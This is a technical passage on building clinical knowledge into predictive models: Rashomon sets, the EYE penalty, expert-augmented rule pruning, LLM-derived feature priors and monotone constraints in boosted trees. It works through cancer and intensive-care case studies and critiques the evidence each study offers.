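A constraint that is cheap in one hospital can also be expensive in another. Suppose that the outcome follows the same rule elsewhere, but the two features are uncorrelated there. The models trained at r = 0.95 would then have these squared errors:

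| Model | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only x₁ | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Only x₂ | 1.10 | 2.90 |

The model that ignores the critical feature does worst, as a clinician would expect. Forbidding x₂ also hurts performance, because x₂ has a real effect of its own in this example. The loss of accuracy at the original hospital is small because the two features overlap, so it does not show whether x₂ is a shortcut.

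### Choosing among equally good models

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that developers should compute the whole near-optimal set where they can, and let users choose from it. If clinicians want predicted risk to rise with a certain measurement, the developer can then remove the models that break this rule. The difference in loss between the best remaining model and the best model overall is exactly how much the constraint raises the loss on those data. If no model remains, the increase is larger than the margin that defines the set.

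According to Rudin and colleagues, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model they see, because they notice flaws they had not thought to mention. Ordinary methods require another round of training for each complaint, whereas a user with the full set of models can immediately look for one without the flaw.

The argument only works if sets of near-optimal models are usually large and varied. Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with credit-risk data, on which a logistic regression and a two-layer additive model had AUCs of 0.801 and 0.806. Shuffling a measure of the borrower's revolving debt raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% but left the loss of the additive model unchanged. They report that similar results are common in tabular data, but the credit example is not evidence that the same holds for medical data.

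They also offer a reason to expect large sets of good models in medicine. When chance strongly affects the outcome, complex models tend to fit the noise, and developers who notice this move to simpler models. In a simpler class of models, a larger fraction performs nearly as well as the best one. Chance strongly affects death and hospital readmission, so predicting them should allow many good models. There might be very few for a diagnosis that follows from the findings by a complicated rule with little noise.

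The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Rudin and colleagues name algorithms that find the near-optimal set for three simple classes of model: small decision trees, additive models with few features, and bedside-style scoring systems. On most problems of reasonable size, these algorithms take minutes, which is often acceptable, though much longer than finding a single model. Fisher and colleagues can calculate the range of reliance for linear regression without listing the models. For neural networks, they describe the calculation as an open problem.

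Even simple classes of models can be enormous. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, cite a count of more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible decision trees of depth 4 on ten yes-or-no features. The algorithms that search for near-optimal trees avoid checking most of them by ruling out whole groups at once. For collections of if-then rules, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, note that listing every near-optimal model belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. They therefore provide methods to draw a representative sample and estimate the size of the set.

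If a developer trains 50 networks and one of the accurate ones relies strongly on the critical feature, a model can do so with little loss of accuracy. If none does, such a network may still exist, because ordinary training might rarely find it. Adding a penalty for weak reliance to the training loss steers training toward such a network, so it can find one that repeated ordinary training misses.

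With few patients, some models fall within the accuracy margin only because they fit coincidences in the sample. Including these models can overstate the most that a near-optimal model can rely on a feature. A developer who selects from many models should measure the chosen model's accuracy on patients whose data weren't used to select it.

### Selecting a model for its explanation

People can also abuse the freedom to choose among good models. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) study "x-hacking", the practice of searching through equally accurate models and reporting the one with the explanation you want. They trained models on 28 public datasets with AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically build many models and return the best.

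To measure the risk, the researchers list the most important features in each near-optimal model, find the feature that appears on the most lists, and subtract its share of the models from 1. A score of 0.6 means that even the most common feature is on the list for only 40% of the models. H2O produced smaller sets of near-optimal models than AutoGluon, but their explanations were less stable, so its users faced more risk. The sets may have been smaller partly because memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models.

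Choosing a model because it relies on critical features resembles x-hacking. The main difference is whether clinicians name those features, and the direction of each one's effect, before anyone sees the models. If they do, the choice enforces a medical judgement. If the developer instead finds a model with a reassuring explanation and then calls its top features critical, the explanation is not evidence that the model is sound.

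Two models with equal accuracy can also diagnose individual patients differently. If each is wrong about 10% of patients, but not the same ones, switching models could change the diagnosis for up to 20%. A constraint that leaves overall accuracy unchanged can therefore still harm some patients and help others, so it makes sense to examine those whose diagnosis changes, particularly those with the critical feature.

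### When a constraint replaces data

Everything so far assumes enough patients to estimate a model well. With fewer, a constraint can improve accuracy, and Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, work out how. In their setting, experts specify how a model should respond to its inputs, for example that it should react more strongly to one feature than to another. The developer checks this on a sample of patients, who need not have a known diagnosis, and picks the model with the lowest training error among those that pass. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new patients is at most

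error of the best model that meets the constraint + 2 × complexity of the constrained class + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of patients with a known diagnosis. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models in a class can fit random labels. (The full theorem also allows for the fact that a model may pass on the sample and still break the constraint on some new patients.)

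Without the constraint, the bound has the same form but uses the best model overall and the complexity of the whole class. A constraint therefore reduces the second term but may increase the first. If the constraint excludes every good model, the increase in the first term will outweigh the reduction in the second.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the complexity falls when the model's weights must lie within an angle τ of weights supplied by an expert. With 100 features and τ of at least 30 degrees, the complexity is at most about B sin τ / √n, where B limits the size of the weights and n is the number of patients. The usual bound without the constraint is B / √n. Setting τ to 30 degrees halves the bound, which would otherwise require four times as many patients. The result assumes that patients' features are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of real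 measurements, and it compares upper limits on the error rather than the errors themselves.

In the two-feature example, estimating an additional weight from n patients adds roughly 1/n to the expected squared error. At r = 0.95, dropping x₂ adds 0.024 to the error but avoids the error from estimating its weight. With normally distributed features, the restricted model therefore predicts better on average when there are fewer than about 44 training patients. If the features are uncorrelated, it predicts better only with fewer than seven. The same constraint can improve accuracy in a small study and reduce it in a large one, so accuracy at several training sizes, as in the prostate cancer study discussed later, is more informative than a single figure.

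## Penalties that steer models of patient records towards known risk factors

When findings overlap, a model can often switch its reliance from one to another with almost no loss of accuracy. In models of patient records, how overlapping features share the weight usually depends on the penalty on large weights that developers add to stop the model from fitting coincidences. The two standard penalties use no medical knowledge. The L1 penalty, or lasso, is the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty, or ridge, is the sum of the squared weights and shrinks every weight, but rarely to zero.

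Suppose two features equal each other in every patient, and their weights must add up to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 however the weight is split, so the software may keep either feature. The L2 penalty is 0.5 for an even split and 1 if one feature has all the weight, so the model will use both equally. If only one of the two is an established risk factor, neither penalty favours it.

Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a penalty that does. It applies to linear models such as logistic regression, and it needs a list of known risk factors from experts. They call a model credible if, among overlapping features that help prediction, it puts weight on all the known ones and on few of the others, while predicting about as well as models trained with other penalties. (Concept credible models, covered later, apply the idea to named clinical findings.)

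### Why a simple mix of L1 and L2 fails

The obvious approach is to use L2 for the known factors, so that the model keeps them all, and L1 for the rest, so that it drops most of them:

(1 − β) × Σ (known weights)² + 2β × Σ |other weights|

Here β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. With β = 0.5, a weight of k on a known factor and u on its duplicate gives a penalty of 0.5k² + u. Increasing u always raises the penalty at the same rate, but increasing k raises it faster as k grows. Once k passes 1, adding weight to the duplicate raises the penalty less. If the pair needs a total weight of 5, the penalty is lowest with 1 on the known factor and 4 on the duplicate.

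The tipping point for other values of β is β/(1 − β). Weights tend to be larger when the penalty strength λ is small, so a weak penalty of this kind steers the model away from the experts' list. Setting β to 0.9 raises the tipping point to 9, but the penalty then barely restrains the known factors. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, models with β above 0.8 put too much weight on the known factors and lost accuracy when λ was large.

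### The EYE penalty

Their solution, called expert yielded estimates (EYE), uses the shape of the mixed penalty at the tipping point for weights of every size. With β = 0.5, the tipping point is k = 1 and u = 0. The weights that have the same mixed penalty as this point lie on the curve

k² + 2u = 1

EYE gives every point on this curve a penalty of 1. For any other weights, the penalty is the factor t by which one has to enlarge the curve to reach them. Dividing the weights by t puts them back on the curve:

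(k/t)² + 2u/t = 1

Multiplying by t² gives t² − 2ut − k² = 0, and the positive solution is t = u + √(u² + k²). With many features, the formula becomes

EYE = U + √(U² + S)

where U is the sum of the absolute weights of the features that are not on the list, and S is the sum of the squared weights of those that are. A different β would only rescale the result, which λ can absorb, so developers have one number fewer to tune.

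For the two identical features with a total weight of 1, the penalty is:

| Weight on the known factor | Weight on the other feature | EYE penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.207 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling all the weights doubles the penalty, so choosing the known factor gives the smallest penalty whatever the value of λ. If both features are on the list, an even split has a penalty of 0.707 and a single feature has a penalty of 1, so the model keeps both. If neither is on the list, the penalty is the same for every split, as with the lasso.

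In the second row, moving a tenth of the weight to the other feature raises the EYE penalty by only about half a percent, so a feature that carries even a little information of its own will probably get some weight. The penalty mainly affects the choice between features whose information overlaps. Wang and colleagues wanted this weak preference because a stronger one, though it would also have selected the known factors, would have inflated their weights even where the data did not support them.

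The EYE penalty does not depend on the sign of a weight. If clinicians had listed asthma as a known risk factor for the pneumonia records, the penalty would have helped preserve the model's learned association between asthma and lower risk.

### What EYE cost in two hospital datasets

Wang and colleagues first applied EYE to *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that patients often catch in hospital. The data covered 143,602 adult stays at a large US hospital between 2010 and 2015, and 1.09% of the patients became infected. The model estimated each patient's risk daily from 4,739 yes-or-no features, including medications, procedures and hospital locations. Infectious disease specialists identified 264 of these as known risk factors. The researchers trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on the most recent one.

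The other task was to predict death in hospital using data from the first two days of intensive care. It used the records of 4,000 patients from a public competition, a quarter of them for testing, with 130 features per patient. The list of known factors consisted of age and the 15 measurements in the SAPS-I severity score.

To measure credibility, the researchers ranked the features by the size of their weights and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the listed features come first. A random order would score about 0.06 on the infection data and 0.12 on the intensive-care data.

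| Model | Infection: AUC | Infection: agreement with list | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: agreement with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| Ridge with a heavier penalty on unlisted features | 0.768 | 0.031 | 0.810 | 0.209 |
| EYE with a shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |
| Listed features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |

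EYE was less accurate than the best rival by 0.015 for infection and 0.008 for intensive care. Wang and colleagues describe the performance as on par, but they give no margins of error. With 1,000 test patients, a difference of 0.008 could easily be due to chance.

In the infection comparison, some of the EYE model's 0.015 shortfall may come from its much smaller size rather than from its reliance on known factors. For each penalty, the researchers discarded settings that did significantly worse than the best one and then chose the model with the fewest substantial weights. The EYE model had about 95 weights that were at least 1% of its largest, compared with about 680 for the lasso and 1,160 for the weighted ridge.

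Using only the listed features is a hard constraint, and it reduced the AUC much more, by 0.170 for infection and 0.069 for intensive care compared with the best model for each task. The known risk factors for *C. difficile* evidently leave out much of what predicts infection at this hospital. Some of the missing predictors may be medically sound but unlisted, while others may be local, such as a ward with an outbreak, and would fail at other hospitals. Testing on a later year at the same hospital cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

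In the intensive-care data, the rise in agreement from 0.131 to 0.671 may mean little to a clinician. The listed features were mostly the most abnormal value of a measurement in the first 24 hours, and the unlisted features included the highest, lowest and average values of the same measurements over 48 hours. A model would therefore score as more credible if it switched from the highest heart rate in two days to the most abnormal heart rate on day one.

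Wang and colleagues also trained the model with the "known" labels assigned to features at random. On the infection data, agreement with this shuffled list was low, which they take as a sign that EYE can reject bad labels. On the intensive-care data, agreement was 0.589, nearly as high as with the real list. They do not say which list they scored this second model against, but it was presumably the shuffled one, since a penalty that favours 16 random features would not be expected to rank the real risk factors highly. Their explanation is that the features overlap so much that the data support almost any selection. If so, high agreement shows only that the model followed the list, whether or not the list was right. The AUC was 0.023 lower than with the real list, which is modest evidence that the clinicians' choice was better than a random one.

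### Two penalties for a myeloma model

EYE acts on the weights of a linear model, but a neural network has no single weight for each feature. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, therefore penalise the network's predictions. They used the records of 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital, of whom 417 died within five years of diagnosis. The network used age, 16 blood measurements and the percentage of plasma cells in the bone marrow to predict whether a patient would die within that time.

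One penalty keeps the network close to a logistic regression that uses only age and lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a blood enzyme that rises with tissue damage. If g is the simple model's predicted risk for a patient and h is the network's, the penalty is the average over patients of

g log(g/h) + (1 − g) log((1 − g)/(1 − h))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree. If the simple model predicts 70%, the divergence is 0.02 when the network predicts 60% and 0.34 when it predicts 30%.

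A little algebra shows what the penalty does. If the loss and the penalty cover the same patients, adding λ times this penalty to the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to replacing each patient's outcome y with the blend

(y + λg) / (1 + λ)

and training on that. For a patient who died although the simple model gave a risk of 40%, the target falls from 1 to 0.7 at λ = 1, and to 0.47 at λ = 8. The simple model already supplies half of the target at λ = 1, which may be why Rachidi and colleagues saw the largest change between 0 and 1 and little afterwards.

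The other penalty uses the R-ISS staging system, which sorts patients into three stages of increasing risk. It pulls each prediction towards the death rate of the patient's stage:

Σ over stages of the average of (h − μ)²

where the average runs over the patients in a stage and μ is the share of them who died.

Both penalties changed the SHAP rankings in the intended direction. Without a penalty, the three most important features were lambda free light chains (fragments of antibody in the blood), age and LDH, in that order. With the alignment penalty, age came first and LDH second at every strength from 1 to 8. With the stage penalty, the three blood tests that define the stages moved up: LDH rose to first place, albumin from fifth to second, and beta-2 microglobulin from eighth to third at most strengths. Age fell from second place to between seventh and twelfth at strengths of 2 or more.

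Only the stage penalty clearly hurt performance. The best penalised network had a test accuracy of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the unpenalised network, a difference of four patients in a test set of 122. It was also the best result from a range of penalty strengths, all compared on the same test patients. The figures are consistent with alignment causing no loss of accuracy, but they are not evidence of a gain.

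Aligning the network with the simple model was unlikely to reduce its accuracy much. As λ grows, the network approaches a copy of the simple model, which classified 85 of the 122 patients correctly, one more than the network. According to the methods section, the researchers chose age and LDH by trying every pair of candidate features and keeping the pair with the lowest validation loss, although the abstract describes the choice as manual. The constraint therefore came largely from the data, so it is unsurprising that it did not conflict with them. A pair that clinicians had chosen in advance would have been a harder test.

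The stage penalty pulls predictions towards those of a much weaker model. The death rates were 16% in stage 1, 55% in stage 2 and 70% in stage 3, but 595 of the 812 patients were in stage 2. A network that fully satisfied the penalty would give all 595 the same risk and predict death for each. It would classify about 61% of the whole cohort correctly, with an AUC of about 0.63.

Rachidi and colleagues also attribute the loss to differences between patients in the same stage, which the network could no longer use. Age is one such difference, because it affects the stage only through a slightly higher LDH threshold for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital data also lacked the chromosome tests that are part of R-ISS, so some high-risk patients probably ended up in the middle stage. The lost accuracy had come mostly from real information about prognosis, not from a shortcut.

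### Asking clinicians about the model's own rules

A published score may fit the records badly, as R-ISS did here. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* instead collects clinicians' opinions on the patterns a model has found. The researchers used 24,508 intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital to derive 126 rules that help predict death. Each rule defines a group of patients by three to five findings, such as age over 75 with low blood pressure and a low Glasgow Coma Scale score.

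Fifteen clinicians then rated the risk of each group relative to all patients, on a five-point scale and without seeing the death rates. This took 41 minutes on average. The researchers ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate. The gap between a rule's two ranks measures how far the clinicians' ratings differ from the data. An asthma rule in the pneumonia records would have had a large gap.

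The researchers examined the rules with the largest gaps and traced some of them to faults in the data. Staff could not assess the responsiveness of patients on a breathing tube, so these patients had the lowest possible coma score in the database. The ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average. Nearly all the patients with missing values were breathing without a tube, so the model could use the ratio to identify patients with a tube. Among patients with a high ratio, which should be a good sign, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

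In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients over about 75 or 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, both known to affect mortality.

The hard version of the method deletes every rule whose gap exceeds a limit. The soft version keeps all the rules but penalises those with large gaps more:

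λ × Σ (1 + γ × gap / (s + 4 × largest s)) × (weight of the rule)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for the rule, and γ sets how much their opinion counts. At γ = 0 this is an ordinary ridge penalty. When clinicians disagree among themselves, s is larger and the extra penalty is smaller, but the formula limits this effect to 20%.

Deleting rules lowered the AUC on test patients from the same database, as expected, because the software had chosen the rules to fit that database. But removing the rules with the largest gaps improved the models on two other test sets. One contained the same patients after the database's maintainers had rebuilt some of the variables, and the other contained new patients from 2008 to 2012. On both sets, the models got worse again when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained. On the rebuilt records, models without the largest-gap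 rules needed about 400 training patients to reach their best performance, while models with all the rules needed about 800.

The lost accuracy was worth giving up because it came from quirks of one version of a database. For the same reason, a developer who tunes λ on the original data would, with enough patients, set it to zero and discard the clinicians' advice. However, all the patients came from one hospital, which changed its record software in 2008, so both tests partly measure changes in record-keeping. When the researchers trained and tested on the rebuilt database, the clinicians' answers brought no benefit.

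Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to build a warning system for intensive care, described in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest trained on second-by-second vital signs. A lasso cut these to 389, and 180 remained after clinicians reviewed the rules and the team retrained the model. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of events caught, rose from 0.48 to 0.52 with the lasso and to 0.56 after the review. Some of the later gain may come from having fewer rules, since automatic pruning had raised the score by the same amount. A comparison with a model cut to 180 rules by software alone would have tested this.

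On patients from the Boston database, the final system scored 0.53, against 0.48 for the random forest at its best threshold. But it caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, typically 20 minutes in advance, while the forest caught 1,109, typically 40 minutes in advance. The researchers suggest that the experts' rules were conservative, which keeps false alarms low but misses events.

### When the experts are wrong

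Expert-augmented learning treats a gap between clinicians' judgement and the data in the same way whatever its cause. The clinicians underestimated the danger of high urea, so the method penalises correct rules about urea along with the rules that reflect miscoded coma scores. Investigating the large gaps before training, as the researchers did, can prevent this.

Wang and colleagues tested EYE with simulated experts whose labels were unrelated to how much each group of features mattered. Features within a group had a correlation of 0.95. EYE still had an average AUC of 0.900, equal to the best of its rivals. But the simulation assigned each group's effect to the features the experts had labelled, so the experts could overrate a whole group but always picked the right features within any group where they labelled at least one. The simulation therefore did not test the mistake that matters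 most for EYE, which is listing the wrong one of two overlapping findings.

*LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that poor ratings of feature importance can harm a model when there are few patients. The paper gets its ratings from a large language model instead of clinicians, but its simulations apply to ratings from any source. The simulated data had 1,000 features, of which 20 had an effect, for 100 or 250 patients, and the ratings ranged from random to perfect.

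One method Skinner and colleagues tested, LLM-Lasso, divides each feature's lasso penalty by the feature's rating raised to a power η. It picks η by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data. At η = 0 the ratings have no effect, so the method can in principle ignore bad ones. But with poor ratings, its error in estimating the true weights was up to 1.64 times that of the plain lasso. Skinner and colleagues attribute this to the instability of cross-validation, which can make the method rely too heavily on the ratings.

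Their own method uses the ratings to set the prior probability that each feature belongs in the model:

prior probability = s × rating^η / average of rating^η

where s is the overall share of features expected to matter. The method estimates η together with the rest of the model, and starts from a 50% probability that η is zero. With random ratings, its error stayed within 0.1 of the same model without ratings. With good ratings, the error fell to about a quarter of the original 29.78 in the hardest setting. They also report better predictions on a private dataset on acute kidney injury, especially with little training data.

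Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, propose a related method in which experts state the probability e that a feature belongs in a linear model. The method then chooses the features and weights that minimise

squared error / (2 × noise variance) − Σ log(e / (1 − e))

where the sum covers the chosen features. A probability of 0.5 adds nothing. A feature that experts rate at 0.1 adds 2.2, so the method includes it only if it lowers the squared error by more than 4.4 times the noise variance. The squared error is a total over all patients, so the reduction from a useful feature grows with their number while the experts' term stays the same. Enough data will therefore overrule a mistaken expert, unless the expert said 0 or 1, which the method treats as a hard constraint.

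Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published any tests. Their way of combining several experts' opinions is probably a weakness, because it computes the probability that a majority favours the feature as if the experts voted independently. If fifteen clinicians each say 80%, the combined probability is 99.6%. But clinicians learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so they can easily share a mistake.

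If two findings almost always occur together and the expert lists the wrong one, adding more patients does not help, because a model fits the data about equally well with either finding.

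## Constraints on the direction of a feature's effect

A penalty such as EYE can make a model use a known risk factor but leave its effect pointing the wrong way. A monotone constraint controls the direction instead. It requires that predicted risk never falls (or never rises) as a feature increases while the patient's other features stay the same. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of documentation for a software package that trains boosted trees, defines an increasing constraint as

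f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

where f is the model's output and the dots stand for the other features, which are the same on both sides. This is a hard constraint. It holds for every possible patient, including those with combinations of findings that nobody in the training data had. There is no penalty strength to choose. For each feature, the developer enters 1 for an increasing constraint, −1 for a decreasing one and 0 for none.

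### How boosted trees keep the order

Boosted trees are a sequence of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The patient's risk score is the sum of the trees' outputs. If no tree's output falls when the constrained feature rises, the sum can't fall either, so the software can enforce the constraint one tree at a time. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, a benchmark on credit data, notes that the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost do this by restricting how a tree may split.

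Suppose a tree predicts death among 400 pneumonia patients, of whom 80 died, and clinicians require that neither asthma nor high blood urea lowers the predicted risk. Real software adds up log-odds, but the steps are the same with percentages. The software first tests a split by asthma. Two of the 40 asthmatics died, or 5%, against 78 of the other 360, or 22%. The split would give asthmatics the lower risk, so the software rejects it, however much it would reduce the loss. The software then tests a split by urea. Of the 200 patients with normal urea, 10% died, and of the 200 with high urea, 30% died. The split would give patients with high urea the higher risk, so the software accepts it.

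Later splits could still break the rule. If the tree later predicted 35% for older patients with normal urea and 32% for older patients with high urea, a rise in urea would lower an older patient's predicted risk. To prevent this, the software passes a bound down the tree. The bound is 20%, the midpoint of the two rates at the urea split. Every later prediction must be at or below it for patients with normal urea and at or above it for those with high urea.

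Now let the tree split both groups at age 65:

| Group of 100 patients | Share who died | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal urea, under 65 | 4% | 4% |
| Normal urea, 65 or over | 16% | 16% |
| High urea, under 65 | 14% | 20% |
| High urea, 65 or over | 46% | 46% |

High urea went with more deaths in both age groups, so the observed rates already satisfied the constraint. The prediction for younger patients with high urea is still six points too high, because the midpoint forces it above the prediction for older patients with normal urea. The constraint does not require that ordering.

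Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, found this flaw in LightGBM. They wrote a version that compares only the groups that the constraint orders. It would leave all four rates in the table unchanged, but it can take up to twice as long. On census records of 48,842 people, their best method lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% near the end. The flaw therefore had little effect there, partly because later trees can correct the errors of earlier ones. Still, a small part of any measured drop in accuracy may come from the software rather than the clinical rule.

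According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints can also rule out every split that its faster training methods consider, which leaves the trees needlessly shallow. Developers can reduce this problem by having the software consider more splits.

### Nine constraints in a prostate cancer model

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested monotone constraints on the records of 85,432 US men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and then had surgery or radiation. The model used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the men were.

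Without constraints, an XGBoost model trained on 68,345 of these patients had an AUC of 0.77. But its average predicted survival rose and fell erratically with tumour stage, with prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker), and with one of the two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. Some of the reversals occurred at values that many patients had, so scarce data cannot explain them all.

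The researchers surveyed five clinicians on how an increase in each feature would change a patient's chance of survival if the other features stayed the same. When most of the five agreed on a direction, the team discussed the feature further with its main clinical collaborator. They chose nine features this way: age, other illnesses, PSA, both Gleason patterns and four measures of stage. The constrained model could never predict better survival when one of these increased.

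The constrained model also reached an AUC of 0.77. The researchers then trained both models on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two performed about equally well at all larger sizes. Their predictions for individual patients still differed at every size, a sign of underspecification.

Constraints can reduce accuracy even when the model is flexible enough to satisfy them. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine directions, so that a higher stage or age could only improve predicted survival, the model did significantly worse at every sample size. This is a severe test because it constrains nine important features in the wrong direction at once. If only one of the nine directions were wrong, the loss of accuracy might be too small for anyone to notice.

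The constraint also does not determine how the model should treat missing values, because it is only a rule about higher and lower stages. The stage of the original tumour was missing for 30% of these patients.

### Six clinicians compare the explanations

Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could distinguish the two models by their explanations of single predictions. If so, developers might train a model on clinicians' preferences, much as chatbot developers do with human ratings. Six clinicians reviewed 36 patients each, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw a bar chart from each model showing the SHAP scores of its five most important features, and had to choose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. Both models were trained on 400 patients, a sample size at which they performed about equally well.

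The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were equally confident whichever model they chose. But they chose the constrained model more often when the two sets of SHAP scores were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds by about 1.34 (p = 0.031).

Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can give useful feedback on such models, but the evidence is thin. They deliberately included many patients for whom the explanations differed a lot, and the clinicians still showed no overall preference. If clinicians favour the constrained model more the more the explanations differ, but chose it just under half the time overall, they probably leaned towards the unconstrained model when the explanations were similar.

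The charts may have been unsuitable because the constraint concerns how predictions differ between stages. A chart for one patient can show that stage lowered the predicted survival by five points, but not that a worse stage would have lowered it by only three.

### A bladder cancer model that stopped using stage

In the prostate data, the overall patterns mostly agreed with the clinicians, and the constraints smoothed out irregularities. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, studied data that contradict clinicians outright. Their 435 patients came from BOXIT, a UK trial in bladder cancer that had not grown into the muscle. The cancer returned in 153 of them. Clinicians expect it to return more often when the tumour is more advanced, but the trial showed the opposite:

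| Stage | Patients | Cancer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Ta (confined to the lining) | 204 | 45.1% |
| T1 (grown into the tissue beneath) | 183 | 28.4% |
| Tis (carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form) | 48 | 18.8% |

Abbas and colleagues suspect the same cause as in the asthma case, that patients with more advanced disease received more aggressive treatment. They could not test this because the trial has no measure of treatment intensity that is independent of severity. Enrolment may also have contributed. The trial took only patients at intermediate or high risk, so those with the least advanced tumours probably had another risk factor, such as several tumours or an earlier recurrence.

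The researchers checked the direction of seven features' effects against two European risk-rating systems. For each patient, they changed one feature to the next-worse value found in the trial, held the rest fixed, and recorded whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this for 50 models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the patients.

| Feature | Cases in which worsening it lowered predicted risk | Largest fall, in percentage points |
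|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The unconstrained model sometimes got the direction of a feature's effect wrong even when the trial data had it right. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in the trial, but the model reversed this relationship in about a fifth of cases. Overfitting is a plausible reason. By a standard sample-size formula, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had.

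Logistic regression was hardly better. It treated carcinoma in situ as protective in all 50 training runs, though at least the weight is visible.

Retraining with seven monotone constraints removed every violation, as the constraints guarantee. The mean AUC was 0.718 before retraining and 0.723 after, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.47). On hospitals left out of training, the models with and without constraints both had an AUC of 0.721.

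They also compared the constrained model with the EORTC score, which doctors use to sort these patients into risk bands. The score had an AUC of 0.628. Recurrence-free survival differed by 39.3 percentage points between the model's highest and lowest risk groups, compared with 17.3 points for the EORTC bands. The comparison is biased towards the model because the researchers developed it on patients from the same trial. They also warn that they calculated the EORTC score from the trial's coded items instead of the published tables. The unconstrained model beat the EORTC score by nearly as much, so the result is not evidence that the constraints help.

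### Why the constraint silenced the features

Under the constraint, the model made almost no use of the three features whose effects it had most often reversed. Of the 18 features, grade typically ranked 15th in importance, stage 17th and carcinoma in situ last. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint suppressed these three features rather than correcting the direction of their effects.

A model that ignores stage satisfies the constraint, because its prediction never falls when stage increases. When the data run against the constraint's direction, ignoring the feature is also the best fit that the constraint allows. For the three stages in the table above, the closest set of rates that never falls is 35.2% for all three, which is the recurrence rate of the whole group. In the pneumonia example, the software likewise rejected the split on asthma and built the rest of the tree without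 it. According to the newer edition of XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, in models with several outputs XGBoost gives two branches the same value when they come out in the wrong order, which also removes the effect.

The feature can keep a little influence in subgroups where the data happen to agree with clinicians. The correlation between a patient's stage and its SHAP score went from −0.85 to +0.88, but the average SHAP score for stage was then only 0.010. The correlation measures how consistent the direction of the effect is, not how large the effect is. An auditor who tested only the direction would find no violations and might conclude that the model was using stage as a clinician would.

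It also explains why the constraint did not reduce accuracy. Stage and carcinoma in situ were not among the ten most important features of the unconstrained model either, so there was little accuracy to lose, and the other predictors made up for that loss.

Abbas and colleagues consider the outcome correct. They argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect, because a protective effect of stage that comes from treatment will disappear in a clinic that treats patients differently. That seems right, but a clinician who asked for a model that takes carcinoma in situ seriously still doesn't have one. The model now predicts nearly the same risk for a patient with carcinoma in situ as for an otherwise identical patient without it.

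A monotone constraint therefore fixes the direction of a feature's effect but does not ensure that the model uses the feature. To ensure both, a developer could require a minimum effect, for example that each step in stage adds at least three points of risk. These records do not contain the right minimum, so it would have to come from clinicians or from patients whose treatment did not depend on stage. This requirement would probably lower the AUC on the BOXIT patients, because it contradicts their outcomes.

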